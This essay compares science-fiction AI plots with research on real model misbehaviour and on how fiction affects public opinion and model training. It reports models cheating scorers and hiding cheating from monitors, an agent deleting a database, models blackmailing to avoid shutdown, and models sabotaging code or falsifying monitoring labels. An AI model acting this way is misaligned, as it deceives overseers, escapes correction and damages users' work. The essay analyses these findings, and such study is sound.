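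Developers therefore often correct a fault by retraining the model and measuring the result. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used to add cautious instructions to stop its models from overwriting users' work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to protect that work without such instructions. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, but equally good at finishing the job without overwriting anything.

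VIKI explains its plan to the detective, and AUTO plays the captain its secret message. Real systems sometimes explain themselves too, but someone has to look for the evidence. In one program that o3 wrote to cheat a scorer, it labeled the crucial line a "shortcut path" in a comment. METR searched for cheating by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Two cases turned up with both methods, two more only in the transcript review, and one only in the score inspection.

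Models may not keep cheating openly, either. If developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so visibly, and would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved. A film can hardly use this danger, because the audience would have nothing to watch if the machine never gave itself away.

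The stories also mislead about the speed of a takeover. Colossus controls a nuclear arsenal from the day it starts work. The activity behind the Hugging Face attack had been going on since May, about two months before the main assault. The deletions affected only one service and one company's data.

The stories also often turn the failure into a judgement on humanity. VIKI complains about wars and pollution, and MOSS about people's irrationality, so the audience may conclude that people should behave better. Better behaviour would not have helped PocketOS, which needed a narrower token or a delay on deletions.

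### "People cause faults, so remove people"

Several of these machines reason that people cause the trouble, so removing the people will end it. This conclusion holds only if the machine values nothing it would lose along with the people, it can remove them easily, and the system can run without them.

The computer on the invented station met the first condition until the company began to deduct points for deaths. It also had an easy way to kill the crew. Venting the air earned 99 fault-free hours out of 100, against 90 for repairing around them, but only because the attempt was certain to work. Let *q* be the chance that the crew survive and switch the computer off at the start, so that it earns nothing. Venting is then the better plan only if

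(1 − *q*) × 99 > 90

so *q* has to be below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. With any greater risk of failure, a computer that cares nothing for the crew does better to leave them alone.

The third condition matters more over longer periods. Suppose the station has a pump that wears out after 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, and only a person can replace it. An empty station runs without faults for 1,980 of those hours and then stops for good. With the crew aboard, the station runs without faults for 90 hours in every 100 for as long as it operates, so its total passes the empty station's after 2,200 hours. After a year, it has 7,884 fault-free hours, compared with 1,980 for the empty station. A computer would keep the crew alive if it were scored over a year, but would kill them if it were scored only on the next 100 hours.

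That gives the crew little protection, though. The computer could still lock them in and let them out only to change the pump, and it would no longer need them once a robot could do that job.

The premise that people cause faults may also come from incomplete records. A fault log includes the faults people cause but rarely the ones they prevent. If a crew causes 10 faults a month and prevents 15 others, removing the crew adds five faults a month, although someone reading only the log would expect 10 fewer. In the PocketOS case, people repaired the damage from a fault that an agent caused.

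A milder inference, that the machine should skip approval because approval takes time, requires a much smaller leap. The machine would still rely on people but act without asking them. This is closer to what developers report. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including taking actions nobody had asked for, although the rates remained low.

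### Would a clever machine misread its orders?

An old objection to the whole plot is that a machine clever enough to overpower everybody wouldn't interpret its orders so stupidly. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed this into an attack on much of the theory behind AI risk, including Omohundro's drives. The nanny of his title is an AI told to maximise human happiness, which it does by putting everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

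1. A machine that nobody can stop must be extremely good at reasoning.
2. It must therefore know that its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. When its makers protest that they never meant the drip, they give it strong evidence of such a failure.
4. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself.

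Loosemore called the assumption behind the drip the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought people made it because they imagined AI as a logic engine with its goals written out as statements. He expected a workable AI to be more like a brain, in which many simple elements settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once. He noted that about seven billion human brains already worked this way, while there was no working example of the logic engine. If someone did build one, he thought it would detect the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

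*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum comment, replies that the nanny AI doesn't have to misunderstand anything. In its scenario, the AI listens to the protest, believes it, and sees that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because they never programmed it to want what they want.

Omohundro's formula makes the disagreement easier to locate because it separates a machine's beliefs about outcomes from *U*, the value it puts on them. The protest may change the nanny's beliefs, raising its estimate of the probability that its makers meant something else from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. But if *U* counts only happiness, the drip scores as well as before, unless the protest also makes it less likely to work. For the makers' intentions to matter in themselves, *U* has to include them, as it does for the robot in the off-switch game. Similarly,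 a salesman on commission may know that his employer wants loyal customers and still sell somebody the wrong product.

So the reply seems right about step 3. The protest shows that the makers wrote the wrong goal, but the machine may have reasoned correctly from it. Loosemore's argument holds for a machine that is trying to do what its makers meant but has misread them, because such a machine should welcome correction.

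Loosemore has a better point about checking. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of his main targets, had discussed giving an AI code that compares its goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky then warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult them before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on whether asking first is a constraint, which the rewiring would break, or the machine is only trying to maximise an approval score, since rewiring the programmers would be an excellent way to raise it.

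### What language models change

Neither side had a machine to test in 2014. Language models are arguably closer to Loosemore's brain-like design than to his logic engine, and they have much of the common sense he expected. Unlike the sorcerer's broom, a model asked to fill a bath would infer that you don't want the house flooded.

They also confirm that a machine can know what people want and still not do it. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

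An answer given afterwards has some of the same weaknesses as the PocketOS agent's confession, and on some other tasks o3 reliably maintained that its cheating was what the user wanted. But METR also examined reasoning that o3 wrote before it answered, and found it working out how to cheat. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem as intended, hardly reduced the cheating. When METR presented one task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 out of 20 runs. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, although they had a financial incentive to score well and some easier ways to cheat.

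More capable models still do this. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol's figure is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, and METR trusts neither number. It also cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

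Both sides can find some support in this. Yudkowsky later added a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people cite it as claiming AI would struggle to understand human values. He says the essay was about how much you would have to get a machine to *want*. The evidence from o3 supports this distinction between understanding and wanting.

But the order in which machines acquire abilities matters too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that pretraining on human writing gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in development. Loosemore's opponents worried about a machine that would understand its makers only when it was too powerful for them to correct. Today's systems already understand a good deal while people can still retrain them, and developers can ask one model to judge whether another has done what the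 user meant. This makes the goal easier to describe but doesn't guarantee that training will instil it.

The behaviour is also much milder than the nanny's. METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign, and a model that games a scorer but usually follows instructions isn't indifferent to them in general. Real models seem to fall between Loosemore's machine, which would correct itself, and the one in the reply, which would have no reason to.

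### Using fiction without treating it as evidence

HAL should not count as a case in favour of either side. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films like historical cases rather than prophecies, pointing out that building a very clever AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

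Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, an advanced traveller who didn't seem very powerful, as a sign that Vinge expected little from connecting brains to computers. Yudkowsky objected that the traveller had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

One of his reasons is that a novelist has to choose a single outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. If each of the plot's four steps has an even chance once the steps before it have happened, the whole sequence has a 1 in 16 chance. Three more even-chance details, for example that the machine runs a ship, that its orders are secret, and that some of the crew are asleep, make the scene easier to picture but lower its chance to 1 in 128.

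A film also influences which possibilities people consider. Yudkowsky says that asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, means jumping to a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits are enough to single out one in about 3 × 10²⁹. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to justify considering the capsules, and someone who starts from the film has skipped that step. He thought the worst effect was that other people's inventions stop us from using our own imagination.

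According to AISafety.info, fiction also neglects some very dangerous possibilities because they wouldn't make interesting stories. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Stories can still serve as illustrations, and Yudkowsky used them himself, as in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which is about a wishing machine and a mother trapped in a burning building. A story can even prove a modest claim, such as that a rule's wording has a gap. If an engineer says that the watchbirds' five conditions can't lead to trouble, Sheckley's surgeon is a sufficient counterexample, because anyone can read the second condition and see that it covers him. But the story isn't evidence of how likely a company is to write such a rule, or of whether a real system would apply it to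 surgeons.

Readers can test an argument that mentions a fictional machine by removing the machine's name and seeing whether any argument is left. Omohundro's reasoning about the off switch passes this test because it depends on a formula and some assumptions that people can dispute. "Look what happened with Skynet" fails because its only evidence is a fictional event.

### Films of 2025 and 2026

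Recent films about AI have mostly moved away from the maintenance plot. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time, which makes it more like Skynet than a caretaker. *M3GAN* (2022) did follow the plot, with a robot doll that kills people while protecting a child. In the sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the doll becomes a heroine and fights a military robot built from the same design.

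*Tron: Ares* (2025) gives the old plot to a supporting character. Athena, a security program sent to capture the head of a rival company, carries out the order so single-mindedly that it kills its maker's mother when she interferes. The hero, Ares, is another program from Athena's company who disobeys his orders.

In *Mercy* (2026), the machine again has unchecked authority, but it has no order to maintain anything. A detective accused of murdering his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge that can have him executed. The danger is that the judge will reach the wrong verdict about one man, not that it plans to get rid of people. Of the four films from these two years, *Mercy* has the premise most like the incidents at Amazon and PocketOS, where a system with too much power could do serious damage through a single mistake.

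## What audiences take from the plot

In June 2023, people shared a version of this plot as news. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May, and the Society put highlights of the talks on its website. According to Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Hamilton described a simulated test that went like this:

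1. A drone has the job of finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final instruction.
2. Its training has taught it that destroying the sites is the preferred result.
3. When the operator tells it not to fire, it attacks the operator.
4. After more training teaches it not to kill the operator, it destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

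The story spread on Twitter and Facebook, and some news outlets repeated it. An Instagram video told viewers that the drone "had a mind of its own".

The Air Force soon denied it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the department had run no such simulation and that the colonel's comments seemed to have been an anecdote taken out of context. In a correction the Society posted on 2 June, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he added, "nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible anyway.

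Full Fact found no evidence that this simulation took place, though it couldn't check every simulation the Air Force and its partners might have run. It also couldn't find out who came up with the thought experiment.

### Why people believed it

Hamilton's job made his story more believable, as did telling it at a professional conference. The press may also have made it sound familiar. In *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a researcher complains about a culture of reporting AI as though it came from the films. Viewers of *2001* had already seen a machine kill people who could stop it.

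The communication tower probably did the most to make the drone story convincing, because a scriptwriter who only wanted to shock would have ended with the operator's death. The drone's trainers correct one fault and run into another, as the company did on the invented space station. People who knew about misspecified objectives therefore had particular reason to believe the story. Even so, several experts in defence and AI told the BBC at the time that they were very sceptical.

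The published account leaves unclear whether the drone may fire unless the operator refuses or only after the operator approves, and the drone gains from its attacks only under the first rule. Suppose it finds ten missile sites and the operator would refuse permission for four of them. If the drone may fire unless it hears a refusal, killing the operator or cutting the link raises its total from six sites to ten. If it needs approval, either attack reduces the total to zero. Hamilton's operator gave the final instruction, which seems more like the second rule, and under that rule the drone would have had good reason to protect its operator.

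A report of a real simulation would have been evidence that drones trained in this way tend to attack their operators. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they do, and that a simulation would show an attack 90 per cent of the time if they have this tendency and 5 per cent of the time if they don't. A report of a simulated attack should then raise the reader's estimate to about 82 per cent. But the story was a thought experiment, which somebody can invent just as easily whether drones behave like this or not, so a reader who learns this should go back to 20 per cent. Anyone who remembers the story but missed the correction will stay at 82 per cent.

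Hamilton was partly right that nobody needed to run the experiment. Anyone can work out from a scoring rule that a drone would gain by silencing its operator, much as Omohundro did with the chess robot and its off switch. But only a test could show whether and how often a drone would discover this during training.

### Do science fiction viewers think worse of AI?

Surveys have mostly not found that people who watch a lot of science fiction like AI less than those who watch little. Such a difference would be likely if films about dangerous machines put people off AI.

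Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, questioned 287 people, 132 of them at a film event in London and the rest online. They marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and filled in a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. People who had seen more of the films tended to have more positive attitudes. The correlation between films seen and negative attitudes was −0.281, so the number of films accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores.

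Riek and colleagues classed *2001* and *I, Robot* as negative portrayals and *WALL-E* as a positive one. When they looked at the films separately, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* were associated with significantly better attitudes, and the effects were small. None of the negative films was associated with worse attitudes. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. They recruited nearly half their sample at a screening of *Blade Runner*, which probably added to this bias. An interest in robots may lead people to watch robot films, rather than the films creating the interest.

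Surveying the same people twice can deal with part of this problem. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, 1,205 of whom were questioned again that autumn. The researchers scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. After they allowed for people's earlier views and for other differences such as age and education, those who watched more science fiction in March had become neither more nor less supportive by the autumn.

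The average showed no change, but there were some signs of opposite changes in different groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who rarely or never watched it. But among regular viewers, the predicted score was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who hardly ever did.

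Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made menacing films seem exaggerated, and that such films gave people more to talk about than friendly ones did. That may be right, but the survey had no questions about which films people had watched or what they said about them. The combinations of viewing, news and talk also explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in support.

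In the same survey, 11 per cent of people mentioned science fiction when asked for their first thought about artificial intelligence. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times, *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith 15 times, and HAL or *2001* 10 times, so at most about 3 per cent of the sample referred to any of these films. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name a fictional machine but no more likely to describe AI as a danger out of control.

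### Which films seem realistic?

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked to tick everything AI can do, 228 people (19 per cent) ticked "take over the world" and 624 ticked "replace human jobs".

People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. People who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were more likely to think so, with odds about 1.3 times as high, but the published counts give this result only weak support. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24 per cent) believed a takeover was possible, compared with 33 (19 per cent) of the 175 who did not find them realistic. If there were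 no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The paper reports a much smaller probability, 0.005, perhaps because the test also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

Those who found the portrayals realistic also had 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic about AI's future, so the films did not leave them with only dread.

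Nader and colleagues also asked about individual films. The table gives the results for three films with a maintenance plot and for *The Terminator* and its sequels.

| Film | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive portrayal | Negative portrayal | A mix of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 43.8% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| *I, Robot* | 51.0% | 28.7% | 22.9% | 20.1% | 44.8% |
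| *WALL-E* | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.7% | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| *Terminator* films | 35.1% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 39.8% |

More people called each of the three maintenance films realistic than called the *Terminator* films realistic. This might help people who want to explain misspecified objectives, although the ratings cover whole films rather than particular plots. *I, Robot* contains both VIKI and Sonny, so a respondent who called it realistic may have been thinking of household robots and found the coup absurd. Likewise, the people who rated *WALL-E* so warmly were probably thinking of its hero rather than AUTO.

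A participant in a focus group at the University of Texas at Austin came closest of anyone in the study to describing the plot. The organisers had shown clips from *Terminator 2* and asked about apocalyptic scenarios. Only this participant thought such a disaster was realistic, but expected it to look nothing like the films. In the participant's version, an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is a misspecified objective, though the participant thought of it as an alternative to what films show. Either the maintenance films hadn't made much impression or the *Terminator 2* clips had made them harder to recall.

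### When researchers choose the film

An experiment can separate the effect of a film from the tastes of the people who choose to watch it. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students then rated, on five-point scales, how clear an idea they had of robots that assist old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

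Students who had seen the robot film scored a point higher for clarity, and nearly all of that difference remained two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot was 0.16 points higher, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Given the margin of error, the film could have done anything from reducing willingness by about a third of a point to increasing it by about two thirds.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also felt that robots fitted their principles better and were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the films at random, so a student who already liked robots before the experiment might well have scored high on all three scales. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may put some people off it, which could explain why overall willingness barely changed.

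*Robot and Frank* is about a friendship, so the experiment provides little evidence of how audiences respond to HAL or Colossus. Appel and colleagues accept that a story presenting technology as a dangerous result of human arrogance might have produced more negative attitudes.

In a 2021 experiment that Brewer and colleagues summarise, some participants saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film, while others saw friendly helper robots. The researchers also presented AI either as a form of progress or as a danger that might get out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the warning with menacing pictures and highest among those who got the hopeful message with friendly ones. So fictional images combined with an argument can affect opinion, at least for a short time, although a picture of Skynet doesn't show why it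 attacked.

Names seem to matter less than pictures. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to draw attention to a complex issue, according to Good Authority, a politics website. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for the idea of a campaign was the same whether the question used that phrase or referred to fully autonomous weapons. She concludes that the campaigners are drawing on a fear people already have. Her result doesn't show where that fear came from, and films could have created it years earlier.

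A thesis by Obozintsev, who tested different ways of presenting AI, provides a little evidence for that. The presentations had few effects on people's opinions, but when participants described AI in their own words, they drew on threatening computers and killer robots from entertainment.

### The imagination gap

People can use a film to think about the future without believing that it will come true. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied this in *Envisioning AI futures* by interviewing 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They excluded STEM students. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely it was, and answered a separate question about what they expected to happen.

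Students easily imagined bad futures, such as robot dictatorships and civil wars between people and machines, often just by naming *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the lack of stories about good futures. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. Another student said that *The Terminator* had influenced them even though they hadn't seen it.

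Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed the films exaggerate something true. They typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away.

One student did mention a film with a maintenance plot, *WALL-E*. She feared that people would sit at home all day, as in the film, while robots did everything for them. That is a fair reading, but she didn't mention AUTO or its outdated order.

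By the second set of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs, although some felt that the tools' fluency made the films more believable. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, so the change may have other causes too. Still, the change is a reason for caution about the two American surveys, both from 2020, when few people had talked with a capable AI system.

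### Too frightening or too far-fetched?

Critics complain that such films make people too afraid of AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* warns that exaggerated expectations and fears may misinform debate and affect research, funding and regulation. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worry that stories about superintelligence distract people from present problems. One said that these scenarios are easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk.

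The surveys offer little evidence for this complaint. Brewer and colleagues found no overall change in attitudes among science fiction viewers, and in the 2011 study, the people who had seen the most robot films liked robots best. The experiment with pictures of Skynet is better evidence that menacing images can reduce support, but only when paired with a warning.

People who show support for AI on Brewer and colleagues' scale may also fear it. Someone terrified of AI might want more public money for research into making it safe, and the scale would count that answer as support. Critics who call a fear exaggerated also need some estimate of the danger to compare it with. If 19 per cent of people think AI could take over the world, critics who say that films have misled them need to explain why the figure should be lower.

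The opposite complaint is that the films make a real danger look like fantasy. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group member recalled first learning about AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem "a fantasy world". Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction, but they didn't test this by describing a real risk to their students. Most of the students thought the films contained some truth, and mainly doubted how extreme the danger would be and how soon it would arrive.

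The drone story is a counterexample, since people shared it as fact even though it resembled a film. The resemblance may even have helped it spread. If so, familiarity with the plot could make people more likely to believe a false report of this kind, and a prominent correction might then make them slower to believe a true one. None of the studies measured either effect.

Both complaints could be true of the same person. Someone might find the idea of an AI takeover terrifying but not expect one for 150 years, and have no opinion about whether an AI agent should have a password that lets it delete a company's database.

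None of these studies compared a malicious machine with one that follows a badly chosen order. The researchers asked whether people like robots, support AI or think it could take over the world, but not how people think it might go wrong. One person could leave a showing of *2001* believing that computers will turn against us, while another blames the planners who gave HAL conflicting orders. The two could answer every question in these surveys the same way, but they would probably want different precautions.

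Researchers could test the difference by giving people one of three stories at random. In one, a machine kills a crew because it hates them; in another, it does so because of a bad order; the third has nothing to do with machines. Everyone would then read about an AI agent that deleted a live database and say what the company should change. If people learn anything useful from the bad-order story, they should be more likely to mention the agent's instructions or permissions. If half of those who read the unrelated story mentioned them, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. Appel and colleagues had groups of 29 and 27.

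## What AI models learn from these stories

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, including fiction, plot summaries and arguments about HAL. If a model learns from that text how an AI is supposed to behave, the maintenance plot could help cause the behaviour it warns about. In 2026, Anthropic suggested that something like this caused the blackmail in its fictional company. There is now good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but much less evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail.

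### How a prompt can turn into a story

During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Given the opening of a ghost story, it will probably write about a ghost. Post-training then teaches it to respond as a helpful assistant, using examples of the work its developer expects. Problems arise when a prompt is unlike any of those examples. For instance, a scene in which an AI learns that a manager with a guilty secret is about to shut it down looks a lot like the start of a thriller, so the model may continue it as one.

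A rough formula separates the influences. Let *s* be the chance that the model continues the scene as a story, *b* the chance that the AI in such a story commits blackmail, and *w* the chance that the model does so when it is behaving as an ordinary assistant:

blackmail rate = *s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

If *s* and *b* are both 80 per cent and *w* is 1 per cent, the blackmail rate is about 64 per cent. Training on stories about well-behaved machines might cut *b* to 20 per cent and the rate to 16 per cent. Better training in the assistant's job might instead cut *s* to 20 per cent and the rate to 17 per cent. Someone who saw only the blackmail rates couldn't tell whether the developer had changed *b* or *s*.

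The original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, reports that the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. This seems to count against this mechanism, because you might expect a model that is writing fiction to do the opposite. But characters in a thriller don't know that they are in one, so a model continuing the story would also write as if everything were real.

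### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses about why the Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
2. Other training, such as training for new abilities, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and Claude filled them with what it had learned in pretraining.

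Researchers at Anthropic now think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for its blackmail in a test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use, whereas the test let it act on its own.

To test whether post-training was causing the behaviour, the researchers put a smaller model through a shortened version that focused on safety and mostly left out training for new abilities. Misbehaviour fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence that the safety training wasn't encouraging blackmail, but weaker evidence about the training for new abilities.

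Changing the model's name had a larger effect. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, and replaced the name "Claude" with others chosen at random. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Omohundro's argument doesn't predict this, since a machine that works out what its goal requires should reach the same plan whatever people call it. The result suggests that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a fact about a character called Claude. It doesn't show where the model had learned how other AIs behave.

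Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They had a model write stories about superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories totaled 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words, and weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a model on the stories right after pretraining, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the transcripts.

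Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and they accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

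Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are less impressive. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the test may also have learned about it from the internet.

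A model that never blackmails anyone in tests may still misbehave in other ways. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers to look for such behavior (Anthropic, 2026). The case studies listed on its research blog include models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

### Was science fiction to blame?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but their experiments don't test this. Stories about well-behaved machines could improve a model's behaviour whether its bad habits came from novels, news reports or its own reasoning about the task.

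Another of their experiments shows how little a remedy reveals about the cause. They trained Claude on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Practice at resisting temptations like those in the tests had already reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, and 3 million tokens of the advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much of that practice. This result doesn't mean that Claude blackmailed people because it had given too little advice.

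The reasoning of the models that chose blackmail also has more than one possible explanation. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model writes that it can't serve American interests, its assigned goal, once it is decommissioned. It also writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and that the stakes are high. The point about decommissioning is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. A capable model could work it out from the prompt, or it could have learned it from a novel or a paper on AI risk.

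In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic said it believed the source of the threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers news, forum posts and researchers' warnings as well as fiction. Press coverage soon presented the belief as a finding about stories, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

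Elon Musk replied to the post with "So it was Yud's fault?" and a laughing emoji, referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026). The joke raises the awkward possibility that sober warnings about dangerous AI affect models in the same way as a film about Skynet.

Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* complained that the company was blaming humanity's writing instead of taking responsibility. The complaint is only partly fair and fits the headlines better than the research, because Kutasov and colleagues do blame gaps in Anthropic's own safety training.

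A direct test would compare two models trained from scratch on the same text, but with the science fiction removed for one of them. Nobody is likely to do this with a model the size of Claude just to answer the question, but a smaller study came fairly close.

### Models trained on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The models are small by current standards, and each cost about $35,000 to train. The researchers kept nearly everything the same except the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out general discussion of AI and any document that mentioned an intelligent non-human entity, such as HAL, in a negative way, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text.

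Other models trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Even the fictional ones had little in common with *2001*. Each document put an AI in a situation resembling one of the test questions and explained why it chose one action over the other. Many read like short articles and had no plot.

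The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

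| Text about AI in training | Matched questions | Other questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The documents about good AI made by far the largest difference, and they helped even on questions they didn't cover. Much of the benefit survived post-training, which narrowed the gap between the model trained on these documents throughout and the ordinary model from 36 percentage points to 25.

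The evidence that ordinary text makes models worse is less clear. A model that guesses between two options chooses the bad one half the time, so a score of 45 per cent is close to chance. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a tendency to pick the first option also pulls a score towards 50 per cent. The ordinary model had the strongest such tendency. Removing text about AI lowered the score, but the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction.

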